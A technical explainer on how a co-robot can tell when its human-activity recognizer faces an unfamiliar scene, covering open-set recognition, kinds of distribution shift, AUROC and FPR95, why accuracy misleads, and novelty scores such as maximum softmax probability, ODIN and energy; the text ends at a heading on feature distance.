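# How a robot can tell that its human-activity recognizer is facing an unfamiliar scene

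## What an activity recognizer does and what makes a scene unfamiliar

Human activity recognition means working out what a person is doing from sensor data, such as video or wristband readings. An activity recognizer is a model trained to do this by matching a few seconds of data to one activity from a fixed list. Co-robots, which work with or close to people and adapt to what they do, use recognizers to choose a response. No list covers everything a person might do, but the recognizer returns an answer for every scene. The robot therefore needs a separate signal of whether to trust that answer.

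A robot that follows a person might have a recognizer that knows only "walking", "turning" and "falling". The robot keeps its distance while the person walks, moves closer when the person turns, and comes alongside to help after a fall. If the person squats, the recognizer has no correct answer to give. Han, Reardon and colleagues (2016) tested a small wheeled robot in this situation in *Self-Reflective Risk-Aware Artificial Cognitive Modeling for Robot Response to Human Behaviors*. They trained its recognizer on those three activities and then had people squat and jump as well. If the recognizer labels a squat "falling", the robot comes alongside unnecessarily. If the label is "walking", the robot stays away, which is harmless for a squat but would be harmful if the person were slowly slumping against a wall.

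### From sensor data to a list of probabilities

*Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of recognition from wearable motion sensors, defines the recognizer as a function f that maps a table of numbers X to a label y from a set of C possible activities. X has T rows, one for each time step, and D columns, one for each sensor channel. A three-axis accelerometer and a three-axis gyroscope together give D = 6. Before the data reach f, software usually filters out noise, puts the signals on a common scale and cuts the continuous stream into windows.

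A robot more often watches people through cameras. Colour video shows the surroundings and objects, depth images record distances, and infrared works in the dark. *A Large-Scale Multimodal Dataset and Benchmarks for Human Activity Scene Understanding* (2025) combines these with thermal images, radar, wearable sensors and skeletons, which are sets of body joints with their positions in space. For *Decoding Psychological States Through Movement* (2026), researchers filmed three-second clips with a depth camera at 30 frames per second and extracted 32 joints from each frame, each with x, y and z coordinates. One clip therefore contains 90 frames of 96 numbers, or 8,640 numbers in total.

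The choice of input determines which activities look alike. Joint positions don't show what a person is holding. *Hi-OSCAR* (McCarthy, Quirijnen and colleagues, 2025) points out that body-worn sensors give almost the same readings for someone standing still and someone riding an elevator. *SMART-Vision* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives jumping and squatting as an example of two activities that can't be told apart from a single frame.

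Most current recognizers are neural networks that compute one raw score for each known activity and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_K))

Here s_k is the score for activity k and K is the number of known activities. If a squat produces scores of 1, 0.5 and 3 for walking, turning and falling, the probabilities are 0.11, 0.07 and 0.82, and the recognizer returns "falling". Subtracting 10 from all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The recognizer can therefore give falling a high probability even when the squat matches all three activities badly, as long as it matches falling less badly than the others.

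### Closed-set and open-set recognition

A recognizer of this kind works under the closed-set assumption. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues described closed-set recognition as the case where all the classes that appear in testing are known at training time, and open-set recognition as the case where unknown classes can appear in use. An open-set recognizer must classify known activities correctly and label the rest "unknown". *Toward Universal Skeleton-Based Action Recognition across Heterogeneous Skeletons and Open Vocabularies* (2026) describes most existing action recognition methods as designed under the closed-set assumption.

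The probabilities over known activities have to sum to 1, so one of them is always the largest. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) gives an example from image classification, in which a classifier with no class for a photograph of rocks labeled it "baseball". A probability threshold would catch unknown inputs only if they got low probabilities for every known class, and Bendale and Boult found this true of only a small fraction of them. They describe such a threshold as rejecting uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes.

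Adding an "other" class to the list helps with uninteresting activities that the designers thought of, but nobody can collect examples of everything else. The examples can also include activities that are already on the list. McCarthy and colleagues note that some activity datasets have a "null" class for unscripted moments, and that people often perform listed activities in those moments.

Vision-language models, which compare an image with written labels, are trained on a huge range of things and let a user change the labels at will, but a model that has to pick from a finite list is still working with a closed set. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested such models on 50,000 images of objects. They ran each image twice, once with the correct label on the list and once with that label removed, so that every answer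 in the second run was wrong. They then set a confidence threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first run. Across six classifiers, and with the best confidence measure for each, only 46% to 58% of the accepted answers were correct. Making the list much longer did not solve the problem, because the models then confused more of the labels with one another. The tests used images of objects and models from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current activity recognizer would perform, but the closed-set limitation still applies to one that picks from a finite list.

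The usual way to let a closed-set recognizer reject unfamiliar scenes is to compute a novelty score for each observation, which should be higher when the scene is less familiar. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system outputs "unknown" instead of the recognizer's label.

### Four situations that call for different responses

An observation is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Uses of the term share this basic meaning, but Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that it has no generally agreed precise definition. For a robot beside a person, it helps to distinguish four situations.

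The squat is a novel activity. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this semantic shift, in which the set of labels that occur changes and the inputs change with it. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) instead defines semantic shift as a change in the relation between inputs and labels while the distribution of inputs stays fixed. This second definition fits the squat less well, because squatting produces postures that may not appear in recordings of the three known activities. Under either definition, a novel activity is OOD, and any label the recognizer picks from its list is wrong.

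Novel activities vary in how closely they resemble known ones, and the closest matches are the hardest to detect. McCarthy and colleagues give the example of kicking, which a closed-set recognizer would classify as cycling. Similarly, a squat involves downward movement, as a fall does, so it may well get a lower novelty score than a cartwheel.

**A known activity can appear under new conditions.** A person walks, but it is a different person, the camera sits lower, or the room is dark. The correct label is still on the list and only the input has changed. Researchers call this covariate shift. Cai and colleagues distinguish changes of person, device, sensor position and whole dataset from the appearance of new activities, and cite earlier work in which accuracy fell by as much as 42.4% under such shifts. Covariate shift also includes unusual examples of a known class. *Out-of-distribution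 detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a vehicle with a trailer, which was missing from the training set. For a co-robot, the equivalent is a person walking with a ladder on one shoulder.

These observations are OOD in the broad sense, but researchers disagree on whether a detector should flag them. Yang and colleagues suggest that a detector should flag inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". In most applications people want the model to cope with a new background, so an alarm would be a mistake, but in high-risk ones, such as medical imaging, they may prefer it to refuse anything that departs from the training conditions. A co-robot falls between these cases. It should keep working when someone puts on a coat, but if its recognizer fails in the dark, it should raise an alarm there. The robot cannot tell from a novelty score alone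 whether the coat or the activity is new.

A familiar scene can still be ambiguous. Suppose someone walks along a gentle curve, and the recognizer gives 0.5 to "walking" and 0.48 to "turning". The training data contain plenty of such moments, so the scene is in-distribution, but a detector that relies on low confidence may still flag it. The robot might reasonably be cautious here, but the risk is lower than with an unfamiliar movement such as a squat, because one of the two leading answers is probably right and the robot can pick an action that suits both.

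The recognizer can also do badly in a familiar scene. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model can do badly on rare inputs even when the distribution has not changed, because the finite training set held too few of them. A detector that looks only for a changed distribution is not designed to catch these cases.

A **sensor fault** occurs when, for example, a lens fogs over, a strap comes loose, or frames drop out. Faults turn up even in carefully collected research data. Participants in one widely used activity dataset wore twelve extra wireless accelerometers, whose readings were too noisy for McCarthy and colleagues to use. Yang and colleagues classify corrupted input as covariate shift, so under their scheme a fault is OOD unless the training data included similar faults. Faults are harder to distinguish from normal input with depth sensors because, as Li and colleagues note, real 3D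 scans are sparse and incomplete even when the sensor works.

A fault and a novel activity can produce equally high novelty scores, but they need different remedies. An engineer may want to record examples of a novel activity and add it to the recognizer's list, but recordings made during a fault would be useless for this. A fault can also be mistaken for a familiar activity. For example, a motion sensor that has stopped updating gives a flat signal, which can look much like a person standing still.

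### Exhaustive training sets and the 2016 work

Han and colleagues' indicator is mainly meant to detect novel activities. They define the problem in terms of the training set, which is exhaustive if it contains instances of every category that can occur in testing and non-exhaustive if some are missing. They take these terms from *Bayesian Nonexhaustive Learning for Online Discovery and Modeling of Emerging Classes* (2012) by Dundar, Akova and colleagues, who worked on detecting new pathogens. According to Dundar and colleagues, a class may be missing because it does not exist yet at training time, because nobody knows it exists, or because people know of it but cannot get samples. An ordinary classifier then misclassifies every sample of the missing class.

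The older definition is slightly narrower because it requires only all classes "of informational value". This is arguably better for a co-robot, which doesn't need to tell squatting from kneeling if it should respond to both in the same way. Both definitions cover only classes, so even an exhaustive training set doesn't protect against new conditions or faults. It could contain every activity a person will ever perform and still come entirely from one room with one camera.

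Han and colleagues also divide performance measures into extrinsic ones, which need the true label, and intrinsic ones, which need only the observation and the trained model. Accuracy is extrinsic. It is also coarse, because if the first of two activities is correct, the outputs [0.8, 0.2] and [0.55, 0.45] both count as right. Their interpretability indicator also takes account of how clearly the output separates the true activity from the others, but it too needs the label. Only an intrinsic measure can serve as a warning while the robot is running, because no one is there to supply true labels, and the true label of a novel activity is not on the recognizer's list. The generalizability indicator is intrinsic. It uses a topic model, which describes each observation as a mixture of activities, and gives a value between 0 and 1, where low means novel.

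Hao Zhang, Christopher Reardon, Fei Han and Lynne Parker presented this work in *SRAC* (2016) at ICRA, a leading robotics conference. SRAC stands for "self-reflective risk-aware artificial cognitive" model; the self-reflection consists of the indicators just described. The same four researchers wrote the longer version, with Han as first author. The project grew out of Zhang's dissertation, *3D Robotic Sensing of People* (2014), which Parker supervised at the University of Tennessee and which already connected activity recognition to a robot's choice of action.

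### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers test a novelty score on observations already labeled familiar or unfamiliar. Two standard measures are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unfamiliar observation gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. A perfect novelty score has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. In FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, "positive" means familiar, the convention Yang and colleagues describe. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar observations that the system accepts as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better.

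Suppose a detector for the following robot gives these ten scores:

| Observations | Novelty scores |
|---|---|
| Five familiar (walking, turning, falling) | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 |
| Five unfamiliar (squatting, jumping) | 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 |

Of the 25 possible pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar observation, the unfamiliar one scores higher in 23, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. In the other two pairs, unfamiliar observations at 0.50 and 0.60 score below the familiar observation at 0.70. FPR95 is measured at a threshold that accepts at least 95% of familiar observations. Accepting four of the five would be only 80%, so the threshold has to accept all five, and therefore every score up to 0.70. This also accepts two of the five unfamiliar observations, so the FPR95 is 40%.

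So a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 can still let the robot act on a wrong label in two out of five unfamiliar scenes. One odd familiar observation, perhaps a walk in a bulky coat, causes this. If it had scored 0.45 instead of 0.70, the AUROC would be 1 and the FPR95 zero. Real tests use far more observations, but FPR95 stays sensitive to the oddest few percent of familiar scenes, while AUROC averages over all the pairs. Low values of the generalizability indicator mean novel, so one reverses the order before computing either number.

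Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common unfamiliar scenes are. Miller and colleagues preferred precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, partly because it changes with the number of unknown inputs. A robot that sees one unfamiliar activity a day, such as a squat, and a robot in a gymnastics hall could have the same AUROC and FPR95, but the second would act on wrong labels far more often.

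## Why high accuracy on known activities does not make a robot safe in new scenes

Developers usually judge a recognizer by its accuracy, the share of test observations that it labels correctly. High accuracy does not show that a robot can safely act on the labels, because it estimates performance only on data like the test data and does not measure how much harm each error does. More accurate classifiers are often better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but only up to a point.

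### Adding up the errors

Suppose a recognizer labels 95% of known activities correctly, and 20% of what the robot sees is novel. Out of 1,000 observations, 800 show known activities, and the recognizer gets 760 of them right. It gets all 200 novel ones wrong, because the correct label isn't on its list. If a is the accuracy on known activities and n is the share of novel observations, then:

accuracy in use = (1 − n) × a + n × 0 = 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76

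Of the 240 errors, 40 come from known activities and 200 from novel ones. Raising a, the accuracy on known activities, from 95% to 99% would remove only 32 errors, and even a recognizer that never confused two known activities would be right 80% of the time. A detector that caught half of the novel observations would stop the robot from acting on 100 wrong labels, although it would also reject some correct ones.

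The share of novel observations depends on the setting and on how many activities are on the recognizer's list, and it can be far above 20%. *Exploring the Impact of the NULL Class on In-the-Wild Human Activity Recognition* (Cherian, Ray and colleagues, 2024) reports data from nine people who wore smartwatches on both wrists during their normal routines. The study aimed to recognize seven activities, including eating, walking and brushing teeth, but 100.90 of the 106.74 recorded hours contained none of them. A closed-set recognizer with only those seven labels and 95% accuracy on them would have been right about 5% of the time. Cherian and colleagues trained their models with an extra "null" class to cover the other hours. A longer list would also have covered some of that time, so this is an extreme case, but it suggests that assuming 20% is not pessimistic.

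### Known activities under new conditions

The sum above treats a as a fixed number, but it depends on whose data the test set contains. Researchers often cut recordings into short windows and split the windows at random, which puts the same person in both the training and the test data. If the windows overlap, even the same measurements can appear in both. According to earlier work cited in *HARENA* (2026), a benchmark for recognizers on small devices, avoiding such overlap lowers measured accuracy by ten percentage points on average. A common remedy is to train on everyone except one person, test on that person, and repeat for each participant. The resulting accuracy is a better guide to how well a co-robot will recognize the activities of strangers.

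A change of device can reduce accuracy more than a change of person. In *BenchHAR* (2026), BioBankSSL, a model that used only accelerometer data, reached 71.9% accuracy on new people. When researchers trained it on one type of device and tested it on another, it reached 54.1% or 57.5%, depending on which device they used for training. The test data also differed, so the device may not explain the whole gap.

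*HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) compared 16 training methods on groups of data left out of training. The groups differed in the person, the sensor's position on the body, the source dataset or the time of recording. Ordinary training, which minimizes the average error on the training data, gave 67.1% and 64.8% accuracy on two groups of new people doing 12 daily activities. It gave 72.8% on gestures recognized from muscle signals when the test data came from a different part of the recording. The paper gives no matching results for data from the training groups, so these figures don't show how far accuracy fell.

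Most of the 16 methods are designed to help models cope with such changes, yet none was best in every test. The methods differed especially widely when the sensor position changed, and ordinary training did best there. Lu and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing a model's settings. Choosing the settings that did best on spare data from the training groups made the model nearly two percentage points less accurate than choosing them using results from the new group. A developer doesn't have those results before deployment, so validation accuracy on familiar data is an imperfect guide even for choosing a model.

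The same benchmark, *HAROOD*, also tested a large language model, which scored about 5.5% on the two groups of new people, below the 8.3% expected from random guessing among 12 activities. Language models have since done much better. *CHEAR* (2026) describes a method that narrows down the candidate activities, then gives the language model information about the pairs that are easy to confuse. It averaged 86.8% on new people across eight datasets, though the datasets and methods differ from those in *HAROOD*, so the results aren't directly comparable. Novel activities would still lower this accuracy. If they made up 20% of observations and the model had to choose from its list, accuracy would fall from 86.8% to about 69%.

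Han and colleagues measured how novel activities and unusual versions of known ones together affect a robot's behavior. Their comparison robot always acted on the most probable activity. When people performed only the three known activities, with small variations, it failed to stop and help in 10.5% of cases and lost the person in 15%. In a second test, people varied these movements widely and added novel ones, and the rates rose to 45.5% and 60%. Because the second test combined both changes, we can't tell how many of the extra failures came from each.

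### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Most skiing videos show snow, so a model can learn to label skiing correctly by looking for snow. Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025), in *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, call this problem static bias, meaning that the model relies too much on backgrounds and objects and too little on how the person moves. Static bias is called background bias when the background has the strongest influence. An ordinary test set doesn't reveal the problem, because its skiing videos show snow too.

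One way to test for static bias is to hide the background or the objects and see whether accuracy drops, as in *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* (2025). Another is to paste the person into a different scene. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) used videos of this kind, such as a person eating ice cream on a basketball court. A video classifier that chooses among 400 activities named the person's activity in 11.7% of the videos and the activity that matched the background in 26.2%.

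The pasted videos look artificial, which may explain some of the low accuracy. That explains less convincingly why the classifier chose the background's activity more than twice as often as the person's. The classifier also got only 6.3% right on a separate set of videos in which people mimed activities without the usual surroundings.

In a smaller test with 50 activities, Zhou and colleagues cut out the background and gave the classifier only the person. Accuracy on ordinary videos fell from 49.9% to 23.5%, but accuracy on the pasted videos rose from 9.6% to 23.3%. A developer who looked only at the ordinary test would reject the person-only version, even though it does much better in misleading surroundings. Removing the background lowers accuracy on ordinary videos because the background is often informative. Someone standing at a sink, for example, may well be washing something. Some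 training methods reduce the bias with less loss of accuracy, or none.

Larger models aren't necessarily less biased toward the background. Zhou and colleagues compared two sizes of InternVL3, a model that answers questions about video, and gave each five activities to choose from. The version with 78 billion parameters chose the person's activity 45.7% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the version with 8 billion. But it chose the activity that matched the background almost as often as the smaller version did, 48.4% compared with 48.8%. Giving the model more frames from each video did reduce these errors.

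Suppose the robot's developers recorded every training example of a fall on a gym mat, for safety. The recognizer might learn to associate the mat with falling. It could then miss a fall on a kitchen floor, even though falling is a known activity, and label a squat on the mat "falling". If the novelty score uses the same features as the recognizer, the squat might also get a low novelty score because the mat is familiar.

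### Errors with different costs

Accuracy gives every error the same weight. Suppose a robot sees 90 walks, five turns and five falls. One recognizer labels all five falls "walking" and gets everything else right. Another recognizes every fall but labels five of the walks "falling". Both are 95% accurate, but with the first, the robot leaves five people on the floor without help, while with the second, it approaches five people who don't need help. Han and colleagues account for this difference by giving each combination of robot action and human activity its own risk value.

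Rare activities make accuracy even less informative. In Cherian and colleagues' recordings, a model that always answered "null" would have been 94.5% accurate. They therefore reported F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of real events that the model detects. On the data they held back for the final test, their best method scored 0.99 for brushing teeth and 0.91 for walking, but zero for drinking and for taking medication. A high average score would not make this system useful for checking whether a relative had taken their pills.

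Whether a missed activity or a false alarm is worse depends on the use. Cherian and colleagues suggest that a system for monitoring older adults from a distance should miss some activities rather than report ones that didn't happen, because a caregiver can check in person. They suggest the opposite for surveillance, since the staff would rather look into a false alarm than miss something. A single co-robot may need both policies. It should probably approach when there is a moderate chance of a fall, but it shouldn't let go of a heavy object unless the person has very likely taken hold of it.

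For known activities, designers can estimate the harm from recognition errors using a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each activity receives each label. If nobody squatted in the test data, the table has no row for squatting. The designers then don't know whether the recognizer will usually call a squat "walking" or "falling", so they can't estimate how much harm those errors will do.

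### What the interpretability indicator measures

Accuracy also ignores how the recognizer divides probability among the activities. Han and colleagues' interpretability indicator, I_I, takes this into account. To compute it for one observation, sort the K probabilities from largest to smallest and call them θ_1 to θ_K. Let k be the position of the true activity in this order. If the true activity is not last, the indicator is:

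I_I = 1/2 × (K − k)/(K − 1) × (θ_k/θ_1 − θ_(k+1)/θ_k + 1)

The first fraction is 1 when the true activity ranks first and gets smaller as the true activity ranks lower. Inside the last bracket, θ_k/θ_1 compares the true activity with the recognizer's top choice, and θ_(k+1)/θ_k compares the next activity down with the true one. If the true activity ranks last, there is no next activity, and the indicator is θ_K/(2θ_1).

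Take the outputs [0.8, 0.2] and [0.55, 0.45] from the previous section, with the first activity correct. Here K = 2 and k = 1, so the first fraction is 1:

- For [0.8, 0.2], I_I = 1/2 × (1 − 0.2/0.8 + 1) = 0.875.
- For [0.55, 0.45], I_I = 1/2 × (1 − 0.45/0.55 + 1) ≈ 0.59.

The clearer answer scores higher. If the second activity were the true one, the clearer answer would score lower (0.125 versus about 0.41), so the indicator penalizes a confident mistake more than a hesitant one.

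Han and colleagues prove that I_I lies between 0 and 1. It is at least 0.5 when the true activity comes first and at most 0.5 when it comes last. If the other terms in the formula are fixed, I_I rises with the probability of the true activity and falls as the top probability or the next one down increases. It also falls as the true activity moves down the order, as long as the activity doesn't reach last place.

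If the recognizer gives one activity a probability of 1 and the others 0, then I_I is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, counting the true activity as last when the answer is wrong. The average I_I over a test set is then the ordinary accuracy.

The formula gives some odd results between these extremes. For the output [0.34, 0.33, 0.33], I_I is about 0.24 if the true activity is ranked second and 0.49 if it is ranked third. Those two activities have the same probability, so the score depends on how the software breaks the tie. For [0.41, 0.39, 0.10, 0.10], I_I is 0.52 when the first activity is correct but 0.56 when the second is, because the formula gives a higher score when the next probability below the true activity's is much lower. The average I_I can therefore rise even when the recognizer makes more mistakes, so it makes sense to report accuracy alongside it.

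On three public datasets of filmed activities, Han and colleagues' best average values were 0.989, 0.952 and 0.936. They tested only known activities and chose the training recordings at random within each activity. The same person could therefore appear in both the training and test sets, so the values may be too high for new people. Some errors came from the choice of features. When its features came from single frames, the model had trouble telling "lifting a box" from "removing a box", which is roughly the same movement in reverse.

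A novel activity has no I_I, so the researchers had to mix parts of unknown activities into recordings of known ones to compare I_I with the generalizability indicator on unfamiliar material.

### When good performance does carry over

Robots don't always do much worse when the people around them change. For *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded 164 hours of human-operated, two-armed robots working with people. They used the data to train policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Across six tasks, the best policy succeeded in 75.8% of trials, compared with 65.0% when people wore clothing colors that were not in the training data and 64.2% when people had different body shapes. Most of the additional failures were object-handling problems, such as a slipping grip. The robot still generally moved out of the way when a person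 reached into its space, but it followed pointing gestures less reliably when the person's body shape was new.

These policies don't pick from a list of activities, so they avoid the problem of a missing label. The researchers had also deliberately varied clothing and body types in the training data, which may be why new clothes and bodies caused only a modest loss. But they had always recorded one person at a time. When they tested the policy on a waste-sorting task with two people standing side by side, the success rate was 65%, the same as with one person. However, the robot collided with someone in two of the 46 cases where their paths conflicted, compared with none of 43 such cases with one person. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same time. With so few cases, the difference could be chance, but an overall success rate can stay the same while a more dangerous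 kind of failure appears.

There is also evidence that improving a classifier's accuracy helps it detect unknown classes. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained image classifiers on some of the classes in a dataset and used the rest as unknowns. Across several small datasets, accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting the unknown ones correlated at 0.95 (1 would be a perfect straight line). On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the correlation across different kinds of model was 0.88 for unknown classes that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for those that didn't.

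One argument that higher accuracy helps a robot notice unfamiliar activities is based on calibration. When a classifier is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct, for example. More accurate models should tend to be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a more reliable sign that something is wrong. This is plausible, but the mathematical argument concerns data from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't guarantee low confidence on a new class.

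A later study, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), found that more accurate classifiers were generally better at detecting unfamiliar images, but only up to a point. The study compared 56 classifiers with the same architecture and training images but different training methods, and tested each with 21 novelty scores on eight sets of unfamiliar images. Accuracy and detection performance had a rank correlation of 0.38 up to the standard version's accuracy of 76.2%. Above that level, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08. Some methods that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, also make the model's internal features for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

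Wang and colleagues had earlier reported a negative correlation between accuracy and detection in large-scale tests. Krumpl and colleagues think this was because the models in those tests covered too narrow a range of accuracies to show the improvement at the lower end. *ICONIC-444* (2026) supports the lower half of the pattern. As the amount of training data fell, accuracy and detection got worse together, especially for unfamiliar images more closely related to the known classes.

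Part of the link between accuracy and AUROC may arise because familiar images that a model misclassifies are harder to tell apart from unfamiliar ones. When Krumpl and colleagues used the highest softmax probability to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, the average AUROC was 0.91 for familiar images that the model had classified correctly but only 0.68 for those it had misclassified. A more accurate model misclassifies fewer familiar images, so its overall AUROC rises even if its scores for unfamiliar images stay the same. If those two AUROC values stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 76% to 90% would increase the overall AUROC only from about 0.85 to 0.88.

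These detection studies all used still images, so the exact figures may not apply to human activities. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, the combination of training method and novelty score explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. A developer who retrains a recognizer to make it more accurate should therefore retest its novelty detector on activities left out of training.

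## Novelty scores taken from the recognizer's confidence and features

A developer can compute a novelty score from a trained recognizer's outputs or internal values without retraining it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025) calls such methods post-hoc. The developer can set the threshold for flagging a scene as unfamiliar using only recordings of known activities, for example at the level that accepts 95% of them as familiar.

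A neural network computes its raw scores, or logits, from features, which are the numbers in its last layer before the output. A novelty score can use the probabilities, the raw scores, the features, or gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the input or the network's parameters changed slightly. Researchers developed most of these novelty scores for still images, so most of the evidence comes from photographs and handwritten digits, not from people moving.

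### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest score uses only the highest probability that the recognizer gives to any activity:

novelty score = 1 − max(p_1, …, p_K)

The robot rejects the recognizer's most likely label if its probability is below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this method on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. When applied to a classifier for ten kinds of object and animal, the method separated familiar photographs from pictures of unrelated scenes with an AUROC of 0.95.

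The probability can be misleading even when the ranking is good. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its top digit an average probability of 91%. The AUROC was still 0.90, because real digits usually got even higher probabilities. A developer therefore has to base the threshold on the probabilities that familiar scenes get, rather than pick a number such as 0.9 because it sounds cautious.

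The method did worse when the unfamiliar material resembled the training data. A classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics separated them from five other topics with an AUROC of 0.75. A program that labeled parts of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, detected words from weblogs with an AUROC of 0.61, and it gave its top label for those words an average probability of 93%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called the method a hard baseline to beat.

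It also has a mathematical blind spot. Suppose the following robot's recognizer gives these raw scores to two scenes:

| | Walking | Turning | Falling | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene A | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.976 |
| Scene B | 3 | −1 | −2 | 0.976 |

If training clips of walking usually get a raw score of about 6, scene B matches walking much less well than those clips do, and might show someone marching on the spot. But its raw scores for walking, turning and falling are all lower than scene A's by the same amount, so softmax gives the two scenes identical probabilities, and no threshold on those probabilities can separate them.

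### Temperature and input perturbation: ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, which changes both the softmax calculation and the input. It divides every raw score by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p_k(x; T) = exp(s_k/T) / (exp(s_1/T) + … + exp(s_K/T))

It then works out which way to move each input value to increase the highest probability, p_max, and moves every value by a small amount ε in that direction:

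x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of log p_max(x; T) with respect to x)

Finally, the network processes the changed input x′. If the highest probability, again computed at temperature T, is below a threshold, the detector flags the original input as unfamiliar.

A high temperature T makes all the probabilities nearly equal, but it can also change which scenes rank highest. Suppose an ordinary walk gets raw scores of 6 for walking, 2.3 for turning and −2 for falling, while an unfamiliar movement gets 6, 1.62 and 1.62. At T = 1, both have a highest probability of 0.976. At T = 1000, the walk gets 0.3346 and the unfamiliar movement 0.3343. A threshold between those two values can separate the scenes, even though the gap is tiny.

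At high temperatures, the result depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top raw score and the others. Liang and colleagues found that this gap tends to be larger for familiar images. Scenes A and B have the same gap as each other at every temperature, so only the change to the input could separate them.

That change works because the classifier's probability tends to respond more strongly to small changes in the input when the image is familiar. The same ε therefore raises the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. Together, the two steps reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% in one test. The classifier in that test recognized ten kinds of object and animal, and the unfamiliar images were cropped from another collection.

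ODIN helped much less with new classes from the same collection, a test closer to the robot's problem. Liang and colleagues trained a classifier on 80 of the 100 classes in an image dataset and used the other 20 as unfamiliar ones. ODIN lowered FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%. With the same classifier and images cropped from a different collection, it lowered FPR95 from 72.9% to 22.7%.

*Generalized ODIN* (2020) criticized the original method for tuning ε separately on examples from each unfamiliar dataset. A robot's developers don't have examples of every future novelty. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of unfamiliar images for tuning seemed not to matter much, but tuning still requires some unfamiliar images. ODIN is also slower than a plain confidence score because it computes a gradient and runs the network again for every scene.

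### Energy

According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), later work attributed ODIN's success mainly to the high temperature, which in effect brings back information from the raw scores. This led to methods that use the raw scores directly. The simplest takes the highest one, which is 6 for scene A and 3 for scene B. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses all of them, called the energy:

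E = −log(exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K))

A scene with higher energy is more likely to be novel. The logarithm of the sum is 6.02 for scene A and 3.02 for scene B, so their energies are −6.02 and −3.02. Suppose 95% of familiar clips have energies below −4. A threshold set at that value accepts A as familiar and flags B as novel.

The logarithm of the highest probability equals the energy plus the highest raw score. For scene A this is −6.02 + 6 = −0.02, and for scene B it is −3.02 + 3 = −0.02. The two scenes therefore get the same confidence score, even though their energies differ because scene A's raw scores are at a different level from scene B's.

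Training raises the raw score of the correct activity and lowers the others. The highest raw score dominates the sum, so familiar scenes tend to have low energy. But ordinary training includes no novel scenes, so it doesn't ensure that their energy is high. Scene B may be novel or a familiar walk in poor light.

Liu and colleagues report a real example similar to A and B. A classifier gave its top label a probability of 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, which it had no class for. The energies of the two images were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, using energy instead of confidence reduced the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and for images of textures it fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

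### High confidence far from the training data

A network can become more confident as scenes get less like its training data. Suppose a recognizer has only two activities and one feature, x. The raw score is 2x for walking and x for turning, so the probability of walking is 1/(1 + exp(−x)). If x is between 0 and 4 in all the training clips, that probability is at most about 0.98 for them. An unfamiliar movement with x = 10 is classified as walking with probability 0.99995.

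Training only required the recognizer to put walking and turning on the correct sides of a boundary, not to make its probabilities level off outside the range of the training data. Many networks are built from linear pieces, so the gap between two raw scores can keep growing as the input moves away from that data, and the exponential in softmax turns a moderate gap into near certainty. Camera pixels have a limited range, so an image can't be infinitely far away, but it can still be far enough to get a probability close to 1.

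Energy doesn't solve this problem. In the example, it is about −8 at x = 4 and −20 at x = 10, so the strange movement scores as more familiar than any training clip. A detector that measured how far x is from its usual values would easily catch this movement.

### Distance from the training features

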